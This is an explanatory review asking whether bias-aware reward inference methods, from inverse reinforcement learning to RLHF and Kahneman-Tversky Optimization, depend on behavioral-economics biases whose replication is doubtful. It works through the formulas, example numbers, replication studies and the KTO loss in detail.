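# Do bias-aware reward models rest on behavioral economics effects that failed to replicate?

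## Inferring what people value when their choices are biased

Reward inference means working out what people value from what they do. Online shops do this when they guess a customer's tastes from past purchases, and AI companies do it when they train a chatbot on the answers that human raters prefer. Most methods assume that people choose what serves them best, apart from random errors. Behavioral economists, who study how people actually choose, have reported many errors that go in a predictable direction. Some researchers have built a few of these into their reward inference methods, including the tendencies to weigh losses more than gains, favor immediate rewards, and let an irrelevant number influence estimates. But behavioral economists have had trouble reproducing many of their field's published results, and a method that corrects for a bias people don't have can infer the wrong values.

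*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A method that assumes people choose what they value will give smoking a high score. It may predict the person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they want. To do better, it needs a bias model, which is a formula for how the person's choices depart from what best serves their values. But a wrong bias model could class a contented smoker as a reluctant one.

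### From choices to a reward function

A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person values. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from behavior, sometimes from demonstrations such as a route through a city or a series of moves in a game. Inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

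Language models mostly learn from ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

Both kinds of inference need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one describes a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better options more often, with random error and no systematic bias. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the rule is

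P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose option A is worth 2 and option B is worth 1. The person picks A about 73% of the time with β = 1, about 99% of the time with β = 5, and half the time with β = 0. Reward inference reverses this calculation. If a rater prefers A in 73 of 100 comparisons, then β times the gap in reward must be about 1. The data determine only that product, so the gap could be 1 with β = 1 or 0.5 with β = 2. As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developers usually resolve this by holding β constant across all raters and comparisons.

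If the smoker smokes on 95 days out of 100, the gap inferred under this rule is about 2.9 in favor of smoking when β = 1. A lower β makes the gap larger and a higher β makes it smaller, but no positive β changes its sign. Random error can explain why someone occasionally does what they would rather not do, but not why they do it nearly every day. Horter and colleagues similarly object that, in rating data, a fixed β treats every departure from a rater's real preferences as uniform noise, when some departures lean consistently one way.

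### Three biases

Hyperbolic discounting is the bias that best fits the smoker. A hyperbolic discounter weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they feel like $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But when day 30 arrives, the person takes the $100 after all. Steady discounting never produces this reversal, because it cuts value by the same percentage for each day of delay, no matter when that day falls. In this example, the reversal requires a k above 0.1 per day, and someone with a lower k waits for the $110 in both cases. Economists often use a broader term, present bias, for giving rewards available now more weight than steady discounting would.

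The same formula can reproduce the smoker's behavior. Suppose a cigarette brings an immediate pleasure worth 3 and a harm worth 10 ten days later, again with k = 1. At the moment of choice, the harm shrinks to about 0.9, so the person smokes. A month ahead, the pleasure shrinks to about 0.10 and the harm to about 0.24, so the person sincerely plans to stop. A method with this bias model would try to recover the undiscounted total, which is −7.

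Evans and colleagues built such a method and tested it on simulated walkers choosing where to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. One walker prefers the café overall and sets off for it, but gives in on reaching the donuts. Evans and colleagues call this walker naive because it plans as if its preferences will stay the same along the way. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. The equations for the two differ only in how they count delay when the walker imagines a later choice. For the naive walker, delay is still counted from the present, while for the sophisticated walker it restarts at zero, as it will when the walker makes that choice. Given an observed path, the program uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate and random error that make the path likely.

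In one trial the walker ate donuts on two outings and went to the café on a third. A model with no time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and must treat the café trip as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. This is only slightly above half, though it rises if the researchers assume in advance that heavy random error is unlikely. The different assumption about discounting therefore reversed the inferred preference. However, a walker who wants donuts two days out of three would leave the same record.

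Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier outings that suggested a liking for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walkers' paths. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This is decent evidence that the program's inferences from behavior roughly match those of human observers, but observers' ratings can't establish whether real people discount the future hyperbolically.

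Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979. In the later version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and not as final wealth. The value curve flattens with distance from that point in either direction, so the difference between $0 and $10 feels bigger than the difference between $1,000 and $1,010. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. A common way to write the curve is

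v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the flattening. The loss aversion coefficient λ is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain: 1 is neutral, and a person below 1 is loss tolerant.

Suppose a person is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. With λ = 2 and a = 1, the bet's value to them is 75 − 100 = −25, so they turn it down, although it would earn $25 on average. An observer who assumed λ = 1 would have to explain the refusal some other way, perhaps by a dislike of gambling itself. In the full theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a way to train language models on answers that people have marked good or bad, takes its training objective from a curve of this family. Researchers still dispute how large λ typically is.

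These methods depend on a judgment about what counts as a bias. Suppose a person refuses a bet because they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). If losing $100 really hurts them twice as much as winning $100 pleases them, λ belongs in the reward function and the method has nothing to correct. If they would, on reflection, wish they had taken the bet, λ belongs in the bias model. We can't tell from the refusal alone which is true, because it looks the same in both cases.

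Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number or impression on a later judgment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described adjustment from an anchor as one of three rules of thumb that usually work well but lead to predictable errors. Anchoring has no formula as settled as those for the other two effects. The simplest is a weighted average, in which the judgment equals (1 − w) times the person's own estimate plus w times the anchor. If w is 0.2, someone who would otherwise guess 40 but has just seen the number 80 says 48. An impression can act as an anchor too. Horter and colleagues give the example of a physician who settles on asthma early and then discounts later signs of heart failure. In a rating task, the first answer a rater reads might affect the score they give the second.

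### What a replication can show

A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure and new participants. Researchers most often count it a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This criterion tests whether the effect recurs, but a reward model also depends on how large the effect is, how many people show it, what causes it, and whether it appears in the setting where the model is used. The answers to these five questions can differ widely for the same bias, and each affects a different part of the formula.

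A bias belongs in the formula only if the effect recurs, but one failed replication is weak grounds for removing it. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, explain that a replication can miss a true effect because of bad luck in sampling, an unnoticed difference in the participants or context, or a mistake in the procedure. Chance can also produce a false success. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the common criteria in a numerical study with sample sizes like those in Tyner and colleagues' project, and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite conclusion. Meta-analyses, which combine many studies' estimates of one quantity, are a better guide if they account for unpublished studies.

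A replication can count as a success but find an effect small enough to change a reward model's predictions. If one study finds λ = 2 and a much larger replication finds λ = 1.3, losses outweigh gains in both, so the effect is usually counted as replicated. But with λ = 1.3, the bet to win $150 or lose $100 is worth 75 − 65 = +10, so the model predicts that the person who refused it would accept. Similarly, if k falls from 0.2 to 0.05 per day, it is still above zero, but the model no longer predicts the reversal between $100 and $110.

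An average also doesn't show how many people have an effect. A mean λ of 1.5 might describe everyone in a study, or half the people might have λ = 2 and the other half no loss aversion (λ = 1). A method that applies 1.5 to everybody would misestimate the loss aversion of every person in the mixed group.

Even when an effect replicates perfectly, its cause can remain in dispute. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication can share a confound or a faulty measure, so researchers can get the same result twice and misinterpret it both times. Suppose people take $100 today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay tomorrow. The formula 1/(1 + kt) might fit their choices very well in repeated experiments. A method that treated those choices as impatience and corrected for it would override a sensible judgment about risk, and its predictions would fail once people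 trusted the experimenter.

An effect that is reliable in choices about money may be absent in other settings. A person comparing two chatbot answers wins and loses nothing, and it is not obvious what the reference point would be. Someone who picks an answer in seconds is also not weighing a payment due in a month. A direct replication follows the original procedure closely, so it cannot show whether the effect carries over to a task like this.

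### How often published findings replicate

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, made the first systematic estimate of how often findings in experimental economics replicate. They repeated 18 laboratory experiments that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014, each time with enough participants for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 replicated, or 61%, and the effects averaged 66% of their original size. If every original finding had been true and accurately measured, about 92% should have replicated. Economists who bet on the outcomes beforehand expected 75%. With only 18 studies, the margin of error is wide, from 36% to 86%, but the replication rate was higher than in a psychology project that had reproduced 36% of 97 positive findings.

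A decade later, the newest large-scale replication rate is lower. Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 social and behavioral science journals. Counted by paper, 49.3% replicated. The typical correlation shrank from 0.25 to 0.10, so the effects explained about 1% of the variation in outcomes instead of about 6%. Economics had the lowest rate of the six disciplines, at 42.5%.

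The difference between 61% and 42.5% does not show that replication rates fell. The newer economics figure rests on 24 papers, and the differences between disciplines were well within what chance would produce. Its papers also came from a wider field that included finance, and across the whole project many replications used existing data instead of new experiments. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026) compared 31 replication projects in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* and found no overall trend toward better replicability over time.

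Original effects come out so large partly because samples are small and journals favor positive results. A small study reaches statistical significance mainly when luck has inflated its estimate. In the same article that described anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and grossly overestimated how well such results would replicate.

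These rates are a reasonable first guess about a finding that nobody has retested, but a poor guide to loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting or anchoring, which many teams have studied for decades. The 2016 project hardly tested these effects. Two of its 18 experiments concerned reference points. One tested whether people work harder when they expect to earn more, and the other whether they ask a higher price for a mug they expected to get for free. Another experiment tested whether a cheerful film clip makes people more patient. None was designed to estimate λ or the shape of the discount curve. Camerer and colleagues left out a 2014 paper on anchoring because it was itself a replication of earlier work.

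Some famous effects failed to replicate, including ego depletion (the idea that self-control runs down with use) and some behavioral priming effects, but no prominent bias-aware reward model assumes either. Ego depletion is also not among the eight biases in BRU, one of the two datasets on which Horter and colleagues tested their method.

A more recent failure involves an effect closer to the biases that reward models do use. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did better on a set of tasks when each task had an imposed deadline than when they set their own deadlines or had a single one at the end. A replication of one of the paper's main experiments failed in July 2026. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif then reported evidence of fraud in the original data files. The journal retracted the paper on September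 2, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely says the surviving records and memories of the experiments are not enough to explain the anomalies, which include duplicated observations, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026).

The retraction removes a popular illustration of time inconsistency but does not affect the basis of the formula 1/(1 + kt), because the deadlines study compared people's performance on tasks and did not measure how they discount delayed rewards. Evans and colleagues cite work on time inconsistency by the psychologist George Ainslie and the economists David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, which predates the deadlines paper.

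## Which biases the models assume and where the formulas come from

A bias-aware method can borrow from behavioral economics the claim that people have a certain bias, a formula for it, and a number for its strength. A failed replication doesn't undermine all three equally. For example, if a method estimates the strength from each person's own behavior, it matters little whether the published number was too high. The papers' equations and reference lists show which parts come from the literature and which the method estimates from data.

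### Discounting inferred together with preferences

Evans and colleagues start from a Boltzmann-rational walker, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × EU). Here EU is the total value the walker expects from the action and from everything that follows it. Hyperbolic discounting enters through a delay d:

EU(action, d) = U/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(next action, d + 1),

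where U is the value of the action itself. The calculation then repeats for the next step, with the delay one unit longer. At the moment of acting d is 0, and if k is 0 the discounting disappears.

Each restaurant brings one value on arrival and another a step later, so the walker can be tempted by the one that is worse overall. Suppose k is 1, the donuts are worth 8 on arrival and −4 a step later (4 in total), and the café is worth 1 and then 7 (8 in total). Four steps from the donuts and six from the café, the donuts have a discounted value of 8/5 − 4/6 = 0.93 and the café 1/7 + 7/8 = 1.02, so the walker sets off for the café. One step from the donuts and three from the café, the values are 2.67 for the donuts and 1.65 for the café, so the naive walker goes in for donuts.

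Working backward from this walk gives a range of values for the café. Any total between about 7.3 and 13.1 produces the same path if everything else in the example stays the same. The walker would head for donuts from the start if the total were lower, and would walk past the shop if it were higher. Evans and colleagues' program gave a similar result, with the café worth more than the donuts, but not too much more. There was also a nearer branch of the donut shop, so someone who simply wanted donuts had no reason to come this way. In the program's results, the walker is therefore either naive or very erratic.

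Each explanation the program evaluates combines a type of walker with preferences, beliefs, a discount rate and random error. The program starts with uniform probabilities over a limited range for each of these.

The estimated probability that the walker prefers the café is 0.59 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.64). This estimate depends on the third outing, when the walker took the detour that a sophisticated walker would take. Someone who prefers donuts would have little reason to take that detour, but someone who prefers the café could still make the two donut trips by giving in to temptation.

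Besides naive and sophisticated walkers, the program includes a type that doesn't discount at all, so it can infer that a person has no bias. This partly protects it against a failed replication. If people turned out not to discount hyperbolically, enough observations would shift the probability toward this third type, and the program would then infer preferences from choices much as a standard method does. But three outings provide few observations, and an equal prior over the three types would put two thirds of the starting probability on discounters. The program also has no type that discounts at a steady rate, so it would have to classify such a person as hyperbolic, undiscounting or noisy.

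Evans and colleagues ran a second experiment without the earlier outings that hinted at a liking for the café. Seventy-one people each saw one of the two paths and wrote their own explanations. They mostly suggested false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or a particular taste, such as liking one branch better. They suggested temptation less often, and the program also ranked it lower, because temptation explains the path only within a narrow range of parameter values.

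In a third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. The margin was 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. People were about as undecided as the program, but they didn't clearly share its conclusion. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for further work.

### Biases as changes to one equation

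Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered more biases by writing each as a change to the Bellman update. This is a rule for working out how good it is to be in a given situation, or state, for someone who acts well from then on:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of the average of [r + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the value of the state s, r is the reward for the next step, and s′ is the state that follows. The average accounts for chance in where an action leads, and γ is a constant discount factor, usually just below 1. Suppose one action brings 2 now and leads to a state worth 10, while another brings 5 and leads to a state worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the actions are worth 11 and 9.5, so V(s) is the larger value, 11. A computer starts with rough values for all states and repeats the update until the values stop changing.

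Myopia is the simplest change. If γ falls to 0.5, the same two actions are worth 7 and 7.5, and the person takes the quick reward. Another version stops the calculation after h steps, so later rewards don't count.

Optimism and the illusion of control change the probabilities used in the average. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising each probability to the power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, an action that works 80% of the time seems to work 94% of the time. They model optimism by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(ω(r + γV(s′))) before rescaling. With ω = 1, an even chance of getting 1 or 0 feels like a 73% chance of getting 1. A negative ω makes the person pessimistic.

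Duration neglect is the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. The model replaces the sum r + γV(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′). When α is 1, only the best moment counts, so a trip with a single day worth 10 scores higher than a week of days worth 9.

Chan and colleagues cite one work for each of these last three biases: a 1999 article by Suzanne Thompson on illusions of control, a 2007 neuroscience paper by Tali Sharot and others on optimism, and a 2008 paper by Amy Do and others on how people rate pleasant experiences. They cite these works as evidence that people have the biases, and give no source for the equations.

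Their version of prospect theory replaces each reward r with log(1 + |r|) if it is a gain and −c·log(1 + |r|) if it is a loss, where c takes the place of λ. They credit Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper as the inspiration, but the logarithm bends much more sharply than the usual curve. A gain of 100 feels 7.6 times as large as a gain of 10 under the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992, but only 1.9 times as large under the logarithm. The formula is also applied to each step separately, so ten losses of 1 hurt almost three times as much as one loss of 10. No value of c describes an unbiased person, because the logarithm remains even when c is 1. A method that used this formula could therefore infer that someone isn't loss averse, but not that they take rewards at face value.

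For hyperbolic discounting, Chan and colleagues use an update that William Alexander and Joshua Brown published in 2010:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of the average of [(r + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′))].

V(s′) replaces the delay in the denominator. For a single certain reward R that arrives after d steps, repeating the update gives R/(1 + kRd). This equals the familiar formula if R is 1, but larger rewards lose value faster. Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) note in *Limited or Biased* that experiments on people have found the opposite.

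A more serious problem is that, for rewards of this kind, the update never produces the broken plans that made hyperbolic discounting useful for modeling the smoker. Since 1/V works out as 1/R + kd, adding a month to both delays adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and never changes which reward is better. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow will also take $100 in a month over $110 in a month and a day. The formula shares a name and a parameter with the discounting of Evans and colleagues, but it predicts different behavior.

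Chan and colleagues didn't estimate any of these parameters from people. They simulated a range of values for each to see how much a wrong bias model harms reward inference. They chose simulation because experimenters who misunderstood their subjects' biases would also misjudge the subjects' true preferences, and would have nothing to check their conclusions against.

Liu and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, used a similar set of changes to create biased investors in a simulated stock market. They acknowledge that hyperbolic discounting fits people better, because it allows for changes of mind, but chose steady discounting because it is easier to compute. In one demonstration, the rational investor has γ = 0.99 and the myopic one has γ = 0.1. Since the investors trade once a minute, the myopic one values a profit one minute away at a tenth of the same profit now. When the price briefly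 dropped by 1%, the myopic investor sold and missed the recovery. Liu and colleagues set the biases by hand. They had no trading records of individual people and were not trying to infer anybody's values.

### Prospect theory in robotics

Robot designers need to predict what people will do when the outcome is uncertain. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots the full 1992 version of prospect theory for this purpose. It combines the value curve, including λ, with a distortion of probabilities. For losses the distorted probability is

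w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

and gains follow the same formula with an exponent of their own. With Tversky and Kahneman's value of 0.69 for δ, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, and a 95% chance as about 85%. The person then chooses between the distorted totals with Boltzmann-style random error.

In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car toward a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fee for returning the car late. Most stopped when the light was 95% likely to turn red, which was the better choice. Most also stopped when it was 5% likely, although accelerating was then better on average. As with the smoker, a Boltzmann-rational model cannot reproduce this with any value of β. A prospect theory model can, by exaggerating both the risk and the cost of a ticket.

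This is good evidence against the Boltzmann rule but weaker evidence for prospect theory. Kwon and colleagues pooled the participants' answers and scored both models on the same answers they were fitted to. They warn that prospect theory, which has more adjustable parameters, could overfit when data are scarce.

Their other task shows why a good fit is weak evidence of loss aversion. People stacked cups with a robot arm and could build a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but most of the 50 online participants chose the stable one, and ten people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. A collapse earned no points but didn't take any away, so λ had no effect. Tversky and Kahneman's own parameters for gains even predict the wrong choice, since they value the stable tower at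 20^0.88 = 14.0 and the unstable one at 0.26 × 105^0.88 = 15.7. The fitted model predicted the choice correctly because its parameters could differ from the published ones.

The model was still useful. In the laboratory, people finished their towers faster when the robot used it, because the robot reached less often for the cup they wanted. The strongest test of its predictions was a pair of maze games with 17 players. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to each player's moves in one maze, it predicted the player's moves in the other maze better than the Boltzmann-rational model did. Twelve players gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower average score to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Both choices fit the idea that people give small probabilities too much weight. But in all these studies, the robot was given the rewards and only had to predict people's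 choices.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds prospect theory into reward inference, as KTO does in another form for language models. A person compares a robot's possible movements through a crowd, and a program uses the comparisons to estimate both the prospect theory parameters and the weights the person gives to five features, including progress toward the goal and collisions. The program recovered better rewards than a standard learner when users followed prospect theory, but worse ones when users simply averaged the possible outcomes.

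But all the users were simulated, with λ set to either Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 or a stronger 3. The experiment therefore assumes loss aversion and cannot provide evidence for it. Tung and colleagues also combine the 1992 parameter values with a different probability formula, exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. With the 1992 exponent for gains, 0.61, a 1% chance is weighted as 5.5% under the original formula and 7.9% under Prelec's, a sizable difference in a task where the important events are rare.

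Studies of real behavior give mixed support. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, tested a prospect theory model on recordings of drivers merging at a roundabout. The model predicted their behavior better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data.

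Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had less success with prospect theory in a study of ten people who moved a handle to a target together with a robot. On each try the robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push. Participants could relax or make the effort to brace themselves. Five braced regardless of the odds, and the other five braced more often as a push became more likely. An ordinary logistic curve, with no psychological assumptions, described the choices about as well as prospect theory. Prospect theory's probability parameters also changed a lot depending on where the fitting procedure started.

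Lin and colleagues interpret some of the bracing as loss aversion, but their equation can't measure it. If success is worth V, failure is worth −G and bracing takes effort C, then the advantage of bracing is −C + (G + V) × π(p), where π(p) is the distorted probability of a push. Only the sum G + V matters, so the equation can't separate a strong dislike of failure from a high value placed on success. Participants also gave reasons for bracing every time that don't involve loss aversion, such as "I trust myself more than the robot", which is a belief about the robot.

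### Models that draw on other fields

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites Kahneman and Tversky as evidence that people don't simply average outcomes, but it takes its formula from financial mathematics. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and others listed the properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Using any measure with these properties is equivalent to judging a choice by its worst average outcome across a range of possible probabilities.

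Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The car braked in 30% of its maneuvers, but one participant drove as if the chance were anywhere from about 50% to 85%. If braking carries a penalty of 10 for this driver and nothing else carries one, the average penalty is 3, but the driver acts as if it were 8.5. From one minute of driving, Singh and colleagues inferred both the range of probabilities and the weights each person gave to features such as distance and smoothness. Their model predicted this cautious driver's distance to the car ahead with 22% less error than a risk-neutral model did. For a driver they classed as risk-neutral, it had 2.6% less error. Like the program of Evans and colleagues, the method can show that a person has no bias.

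The choice of bias model sometimes changed the inferred values. The cautious driver's weights were much the same under the risk-sensitive and risk-neutral models. For another driver, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.64 under the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 under the risk-neutral one. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver better, which favors 0.64, but there was no independent measure of what the driver wanted.

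Several newer methods deal with short-sightedness or attention, and they also draw little on behavioral economics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) presents a way to learn a separate discount factor for each person and a reward function they all share. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what a driver pays attention to. They demonstrated this on a large scale with AI-controlled drivers in traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company.

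Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. They cite experiments in which models with limited planning explained people's choices better than models with unlimited planning. Their method trains several simulated planners with the same reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. The method then finds the mix of planners that best matches people's behavior in each situation.

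In a road-crossing game with 52 participants, the method predicted 65% of actions correctly, against 55% for a standard method. In a driving game with 47 participants, it predicted 72%, against 63% for the standard method. Plain imitation, which infers no rewards, did better than both, at 69% and 79%. The rewards changed much less than the predictions. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game, about as well as two runs of the same method agreed (0.80 to 0.88). In these games, a more realistic model of planning mostly improved the predictions, and it is unclear whether it brought the rewards closer to what people wanted.

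### The assumptions side by side

Most of the methods tested on real people estimate the strength of the bias from behavior, so Kwon and colleagues would not have to change anything if new studies showed that λ is typically 1.3 rather than 2.25. These methods do depend on the shape of the formula, which a replication doesn't test if it only measures whether an effect recurs. Published numbers matter more where researchers choose the strength themselves, as they do in simulations. Horter and colleagues avoid formulas for particular biases. They use a language model to estimate the probability D that a rating is biased, and their method lowers β accordingly.

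| Method | Assumed bias | Formula | Source cited | How the strength is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Hyperbolic discounting | U/(1 + kd) | Ainslie (2001) | Inferred per person; can be absent |
| Chan and colleagues | Loss aversion | log(1 + r) for gains, −c·log(1 − r) for losses | Kahneman and Tversky (1979) | Fixed in advance |
| Chan and colleagues | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V)/(1 + kV) | Alexander and Brown (2010) | Fixed in advance |
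| Chan and colleagues | Myopia | Lower γ, or only h steps | None | Fixed in advance |
| Chan and colleagues | Optimism | Probability × exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled | Sharot and others (2007) | Fixed in advance |
| Chan and colleagues | Illusion of control | Probability to the power n, rescaled | Thompson (1999) | Fixed in advance |
| Chan and colleagues | Duration neglect | Larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | Do and others (2008) | Fixed in advance |
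| Liu and colleagues | Myopia (one of five types) | Lower γ | Thaler and others (1997), among others | Fixed in advance |
| Kwon and colleagues | Loss aversion and distorted probabilities | Value curve with λ, and w(p) | Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | Fitted to pooled choices; per person in the mazes |
| Tung and colleagues | Loss aversion and distorted probabilities | Value curve with λ, and exp(−(−ln p)^γ) | Tversky and Kahneman (1992); Prelec (1998) | Fitted together with the reward, for simulated users |
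| Lin and colleagues | Distorted probabilities | −C + (G + V) × π(p) | Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | Fitted per person |
| Singh and colleagues | Aversion to risk and to unknown odds | Worst average cost over a range of probabilities | Artzner and others (1999) | Inferred per person; can be absent |
| Kim and colleagues | Limited planning | Rewards summed over h steps, plus an estimate of the rest | Huys and others (2012); Keramati and others (2016) | Inferred for each situation |
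| Horter and colleagues | Any bias the language model detects | β = logistic(k(θ − D)), with k and θ tuned | None for the formula | Estimated for each rating |

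## Training language models with a prospect-theory loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) from the 1992 value curve. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method it most often competes with, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If KTO works because people are loss averse, doubts about loss aversion are also doubts about KTO. But the adaptation dropped several parts of the 1992 curve.

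### From dollars to text

The 1992 value curve is a power curve for amounts of money, with a median exponent of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. A chatbot's answer has no price, so Ethayarajh and colleagues measure it by how much training has changed its probability. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and train the other copy. The reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

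r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If training makes an answer three times as likely, its reward is 1.1 nats. If training makes it half as likely, its reward is −0.7.

It is odd to call the log ratio a reward, since it doesn't depend directly on whether anyone likes the answer. The justification comes from RLHF, in which developers penalize the model for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible model under this penalty raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the log ratio can stand in for the reward. DPO relies on the same result.

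In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point for the preferred one. KTO has no second answer, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people compare an answer with everything the model might have written. The reference point, z₀, is therefore the average reward of the model's own answers. This equals the KL divergence between the two copies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Sampling new answers is slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and uses zero if the average is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They add that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to answers they have judged recently.

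The power curve made training numerically unstable, so they replaced it with the logistic curve:

v(x, y) = λ_D × logistic(β(r − z₀)) for good answers, and

v(x, y) = λ_U × logistic(β(z₀ − r)) for bad answers.

Training maximizes the average of these values. D and U stand for desirable and undesirable. Here β sets how fast the curve flattens, whereas in the Boltzmann rule it described how reliably a rater chooses. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a desirable answer has a value of 0.50 if its reward is at the reference point, 0.73 if it is 10 nats above, and 0.99 if it is 50 nats above. Rewards can be this large because the log ratio adds up over all the words of an answer. Under the 1992 curve, a gain of 50 nats has 4.1 times the value of a gain of 10. Under this logistic curve, with value measured from the reference point, it has 2.1 times the value, and no gain has more than 2.2 times the value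 of a gain of 10.

Finally, Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped probability weighting, prospect theory's distortion of probabilities, because users, unlike people offered a gamble, never see the full range of a model's possible answers with their probabilities.

### How much loss aversion is left

In the 1992 curve, λ multiplies the value of every outcome below the reference point. KTO instead sets its weights by label, so λ_D applies to a good answer whether it falls above or below the reference point. Whatever λ_D is, falling 10 nats below that point lowers the value by exactly as much as rising 10 nats above it raises the value. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that once training has succeeded, all good answers will lie above the reference point and all bad ones below it, so λ_U/λ_D will correspond to the original λ. They acknowledge that this isn't true during training, and leave a version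 with a real asymmetry to future work.

By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so even on this reading KTO is neutral between losses and gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

λ_D × n_D / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 1.5,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad answers. If the numbers are equal, this means a λ between 0.67 and 1, which is loss tolerant. To reproduce the λ of 2.25, a developer would have to set λ_D to 0.44 with λ_U at 1, far outside the recommended range. Ethayarajh and colleagues do suggest that a heavier weight on bad answers might suit a task like preventing toxic output. But such a weight would express what the developer most wants to avoid, not how people perceive losses.

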